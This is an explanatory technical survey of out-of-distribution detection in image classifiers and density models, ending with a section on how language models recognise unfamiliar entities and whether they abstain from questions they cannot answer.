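Li and colleagues tested several popular remedies, including combining scores that might fail on different inputs. Adding the Mahalanobis score to the highest softmax probability helped some networks detect textures, but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. If a network gives dogs the same features as cats, it also gives them the same logits, so both scores fail.

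Larger networks learn more features and generally do better, but performance improves slowly with size. With a ResNet-50, a standard network of moderate size, the softmax score accepted 77% of ImageNet-OOD images at the usual threshold. With the largest network tested, which had trained on images from across the internet, it still accepted 56%, and even the oracle had an error of more than 5%. Some networks did much better after training on a larger version of ImageNet, but the ImageNet-OOD images come from that collection, so those networks had already seen similar images.

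Another remedy is to measure epistemic uncertainty, which is uncertainty about the right hypothesis, in this case the right weights for the network. A program can train several networks and split the entropy of their combined forecast:

entropy of the average forecast = average entropy of the forecasts + disagreement.

If one network gives two classes 90% and 10% and another gives them 10% and 90%, the average forecast has an entropy of 1 bit, of which 0.53 bits are disagreement. If both networks give each class 50%, the entropy is still 1 bit but the disagreement is zero. Measuring disagreement therefore avoids mistaking an ambiguous image for an unfamiliar one. But if every network confidently calls a dog a truck, they don't disagree, so this measure won't flag the image as unfamiliar.

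Li and colleagues add that with unlimited familiar data, the posterior settles on one set of weights and the disagreement disappears, even though unfamiliar inputs still exist. They fitted a Bayesian last layer to distinguish airplanes, dogs and trucks, and it got worse at detecting other images as the training set grew. How far this generalises depends on the hypothesis set. In the parcel example, rules with a second cut-off disagreed about a 100 kg parcel, and no number of light parcels would resolve that disagreement. A single linear layer allows much less disagreement of this kind.

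Outlier exposure trains a network to make low-confidence predictions on a set of unfamiliar images. In Li and colleagues' test on CIFAR-10, it improved the detection of most new classes, but not of handwritten digits, which look nothing like the outliers used in training. It also cut accuracy by more than 10% on altered or differently sourced images of known classes, because the network had learned to make low-confidence predictions on anything unusual.

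Adding an explicit "other" class has a similar limitation. Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of "other". It rejected bottles and cans, which resemble cups, but often failed to reject hamsters and mice.

They recommend estimating the probability that an input came from a different source. AdaDetect comes closer to this than the scores above because it also learns from unlabelled test items.

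### Predicting errors instead

A user may care more about whether the network will classify an image correctly than about where the image came from. A score that does not separate ambiguous familiar images from unfamiliar ones can still be useful to that user, because the network is likely to be wrong about both.

*One Model, Many Behaviors* (Krumpl, Avenhaus and Possegger, 2026) tested 21 scores on 56 ResNet-50 networks trained on ImageNet in different ways. The table shows the average AUROC of three scores on three tasks. GRAM compares statistics of an input's features, taken from many layers of the network, with those of the training data.

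| Score | Correct vs wrong predictions on familiar images | Correctly classified vs unfamiliar images | Misclassified vs unfamiliar images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest softmax probability | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.68 |
| Nearest neighbours | 0.63 | 0.89 | 0.84 |
| GRAM | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

The softmax score predicts errors well. GRAM can't predict them at all, but it scores a familiar image as familiar even when the network misclassifies it. The right choice depends on whether the user wants to avoid wrong answers or find data from a new source.

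In this study, the finding that more accurate classifiers are better at rejecting unknown inputs held only up to the 76% accuracy of the standard ResNet-50. Above that, detection got slightly worse on average, because some training methods that raise accuracy also make the features of familiar and unfamiliar images overlap more.

A program can use separate scores to detect outliers and likely misclassifications. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) accept a prediction only if an OOD score and a confidence score both pass their thresholds. Adding an OOD score to the softmax probability helped clearly with images far from the training data but little with near ones, even though one of their two measures picks the best pair of thresholds for the test data, so that a second score can never lower the result.

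OOD scores also have a theoretical defence, since benchmarks may be easier than the worst cases in the impossibility theorems. Garov and Chaudhuri note that a suitably trained network's feature space often has gaps between familiar and unfamiliar data. Such gaps could explain the good results on images far from the training data, but the network that gave cats and dogs the same features had no such gap.

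### When unfamiliar images are more probable

Density models can give unfamiliar images a higher probability density than familiar ones. They seem better suited than classifiers to recognising unfamiliar images, because they learn the distribution of the training images and should give low density to images unlike them. Nalisnick and colleagues, who later proposed the typicality check for image models, were among the researchers who reported the problem around 2018. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) shows it in Glow, a type of density model, which gave higher densities to pictures of house numbers whether it was trained on CIFAR-10 or on photographs of celebrities' faces. The effect was stronger when the training images were more complex than the unfamiliar ones.

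A simple example shows how complexity can have this effect. Suppose an image consists of 3,072 independent values, each drawn from a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, and the density model has learned this distribution exactly. The model then receives smoother images, whose values have the same average but a standard deviation of only 0.5. These values lie closer to the centre of the bell curve, so their log density is higher by an average of 0.375 nats per value, or 1,152 nats per image. The typical-set check would flag these images because their density is unusually high, but a detector that flags only low density would accept them.

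Another explanation is that the models learn mostly how neighbouring pixels relate, and much less about what the image shows. Li and colleagues found support for this in a diffusion model, which generates images by gradually removing noise. Although trained only on ImageNet, the model could often reconstruct noisy pictures of textures accurately. It was very poor at detecting textures as out-of-distribution, but reasonably good at detecting images from iNaturalist.

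They also argue that even a perfect density model would answer the wrong question. The evidence that x came from another source is the ratio

density of x under the other source / density of x under the familiar source,

and a density model supplies only the denominator. Suppose familiar values follow a bell curve centred on 0 and unfamiliar ones a bell curve centred on 2, both with a standard deviation of 1. A detector that uses the correct density for familiar values has an AUROC of 0.86, because it also treats very negative values as suspicious. If its density model wrongly puts the centre far below zero, it ranks small values as more familiar than large ones, and the AUROC rises to 0.92. A worse description of the familiar data can therefore make a better detector. Li and colleagues observed this with ImageNet features too. As they made the covariance matrix in the Mahalanobis distance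 less accurate, the detection of ImageNet-OOD steadily improved.

Density also depends on how finely the model categorises observations. In one example, the familiar data contain 1,000 breeds of dog and 10 breeds of cat. If dogs and cats are equally common overall, a typical dog breed is 100 times rarer than a typical cat breed, so a model that tracks breeds will make dogs look unfamiliar. If the aim is to detect other species, the model should treat all dogs alike.

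*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes two of the corrections researchers have tried. A likelihood ratio compares the model's density for an image with the density from a second model, for example one that captures only the background. Likelihood regret measures how much the likelihood would rise if the model were adapted to that image. Both resemble a bet against a hypothesis because they compare the hypothesis with a rival.

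Kim (2026), in *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, compares each image with a stored collection of familiar ones and alters it more strongly the less similar it is. The density model then usually gives familiar images higher likelihoods than unfamiliar ones. The method still worked when the model received noise in place of the original image, which suggests that detection depends mostly on the comparison with stored images.

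### The "invisible gorilla" effect

Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) found in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that unfamiliar inputs can be easier to detect when they resemble familiar ones more closely, although researchers usually assume the opposite. They trained networks to classify skin lesions as malignant or benign, using only photographs without ink marks, rulers or colour charts. They tested whether 40 detection methods would flag photographs that contained ink or colour charts. Red ink, which resembles the colour of a lesion, was easier to detect than black ink. The AUROC of the Mahalanobis distance was 31.5% higher for red ink than for black.

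The name comes from a psychology experiment in which people counted the passes between basketball players in white shirts. Many failed to notice a person in a black gorilla suit walking through the scene.

Red and black marks might have appeared on different kinds of photographs, so Anthony and colleagues digitally recoloured the charts. Most methods still did worse when the chart's colour differed from the lesion's. In another experiment, they trained networks to recognise enlarged hearts, which appear bright on chest X-rays, and added small squares to the test images. Changing the squares from bright to dark lowered the AUROC by 6.3%. When they darkened the hearts in the training images, dark squares became easier to detect than bright ones. The difference was therefore due to the training task and not a general property of bright squares.

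On the photographs with real marks, feature-based methods lost an average of 7.1 points of AUROC when the colour was dissimilar. Methods based on the network's confidence lost 1.5 points, though they were often less accurate to begin with. The feature-based methods probably lost more because differences in colour tended to fall along directions in which familiar features already vary a lot, and the Mahalanobis distance gives deviations in those directions little weight.

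Random colour changes during training did not reliably solve the problem, and strong ones reduced classification accuracy by 5.5 points. Removing the five feature directions most sensitive to the colour of the marks worked better. Anthony and colleagues identified these directions with colour charts, and removing them also narrowed the gap for ink. But finding them required examples of unfamiliar marks, and Li and colleagues described the same difficulty in choosing features.

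The missed marks matter because the networks' accuracy was 9 points lower on photographs with black ink and 20 points lower on those with purple ink.

### Moving features towards known classes

Some methods adjust an image's features before scoring them. One approach is to pull the features towards the nearest known class, since familiar images should fit there more easily. Wang and Xiao (2026) examined this idea in *Attraction—Ranking Mismatch in Out-of-Distribution Detection*. They pulled a new image's features step by step towards stored training features and scored the image by its strongest match with any class along the way.

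The score can never fall under this rule, but the AUROC can. Suppose a familiar image scores 0.6 and an unfamiliar one 0.5. If the movement raises the scores to 0.7 and 0.8, both images look more familiar than before and their order is now wrong. When there are no ties, the change in AUROC is exactly

share of pairs that the movement corrects − share of pairs that it spoils.

Wang and Xiao chose a version that raised the AUROC on ImageNet from 71.8% to 72.9%, then applied the same rule to three other benchmarks. The AUROC fell in all nine runs, by an average of 1.4 points on CIFAR-10, 0.4 on CIFAR-100 and 0.6 on a 200-class version of ImageNet. The best-matching class stayed the same for all 20,205 paths they checked, so the features had not drifted to the wrong class.

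They also proved that no fixed adjustment of a score can improve the AUROC for every pair of sources. If an adjustment reverses the order of two inputs, it lowers the AUROC when the familiar source produces only the input that originally scored higher and the unfamiliar source produces only the other. If it never reverses or ties any pair, the AUROC stays the same unless the adjustment separates inputs that originally had equal scores.

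The effect of a small adjustment on the AUROC depends on pairs whose scores are already almost equal. In a separate test, the average change among the closest 5% of pairs correctly predicted whether the AUROC would rise or fall in 14 of 15 runs. The AUROC changed by at most about 0.2 points on average for any benchmark, so this method is useful for checking an adjustment before using it, but not yet for building a better detector.

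### Unfamiliar questions in language models

Confidence scores can also fail on text. Li and colleagues tested BART, a language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Its training sentences came from many genres, including fiction and conversation. With the threshold set to accept 95% of familiar examples, four confidence scores accepted 95% to 96% of sentence pairs derived from image captions, no better than chance. They also accepted 83% to 88% of pairs adapted from a question-answering dataset. The caption pairs involve the same task as the training data, so accepting them may do little harm. The question-answering pairs involve a different task with different labels, so BART's answers to them could be meaningless.

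A related problem arises when someone asks a chatbot about a person or film it has no information about. In *Do I Know This Entity?* (2025), Javier Ferrando and colleagues used sparse autoencoders, which break a language model's internal activity into simpler components. They found some components that respond to names the model recognises and others that respond to names it does not. Artificially activating these components could make the model refuse questions about well-known people and films, or invent facts about unknown ones instead of declining to answer.

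In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, also from 2025, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic described a similar mechanism in Claude 3.5 Haiku. By default, components associated with declining to answer are active, and recognising a name suppresses them. The model therefore said which sport Michael Jordan plays but declined to guess for an invented name. The mechanism fails when a name is familiar but the requested fact is not, because it tests for familiarity with the person rather than the fact. Asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a famous one that he did not write.

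An internal signal is useful only if the model acts on it. AbstentionBench, which Polina Kirichenko and colleagues published in 2025, uses 20 datasets to test whether language models decline to answer questions that have no known answer, lack necessary details or rest on a false premise. None of the 20 models they tested handled all these cases reliably, and larger models were hardly better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning made models 24% worse at abstaining on average, even in mathematics and science, which such training emphasises. Careful instructions made the models abstain more often but did not solve the problem.
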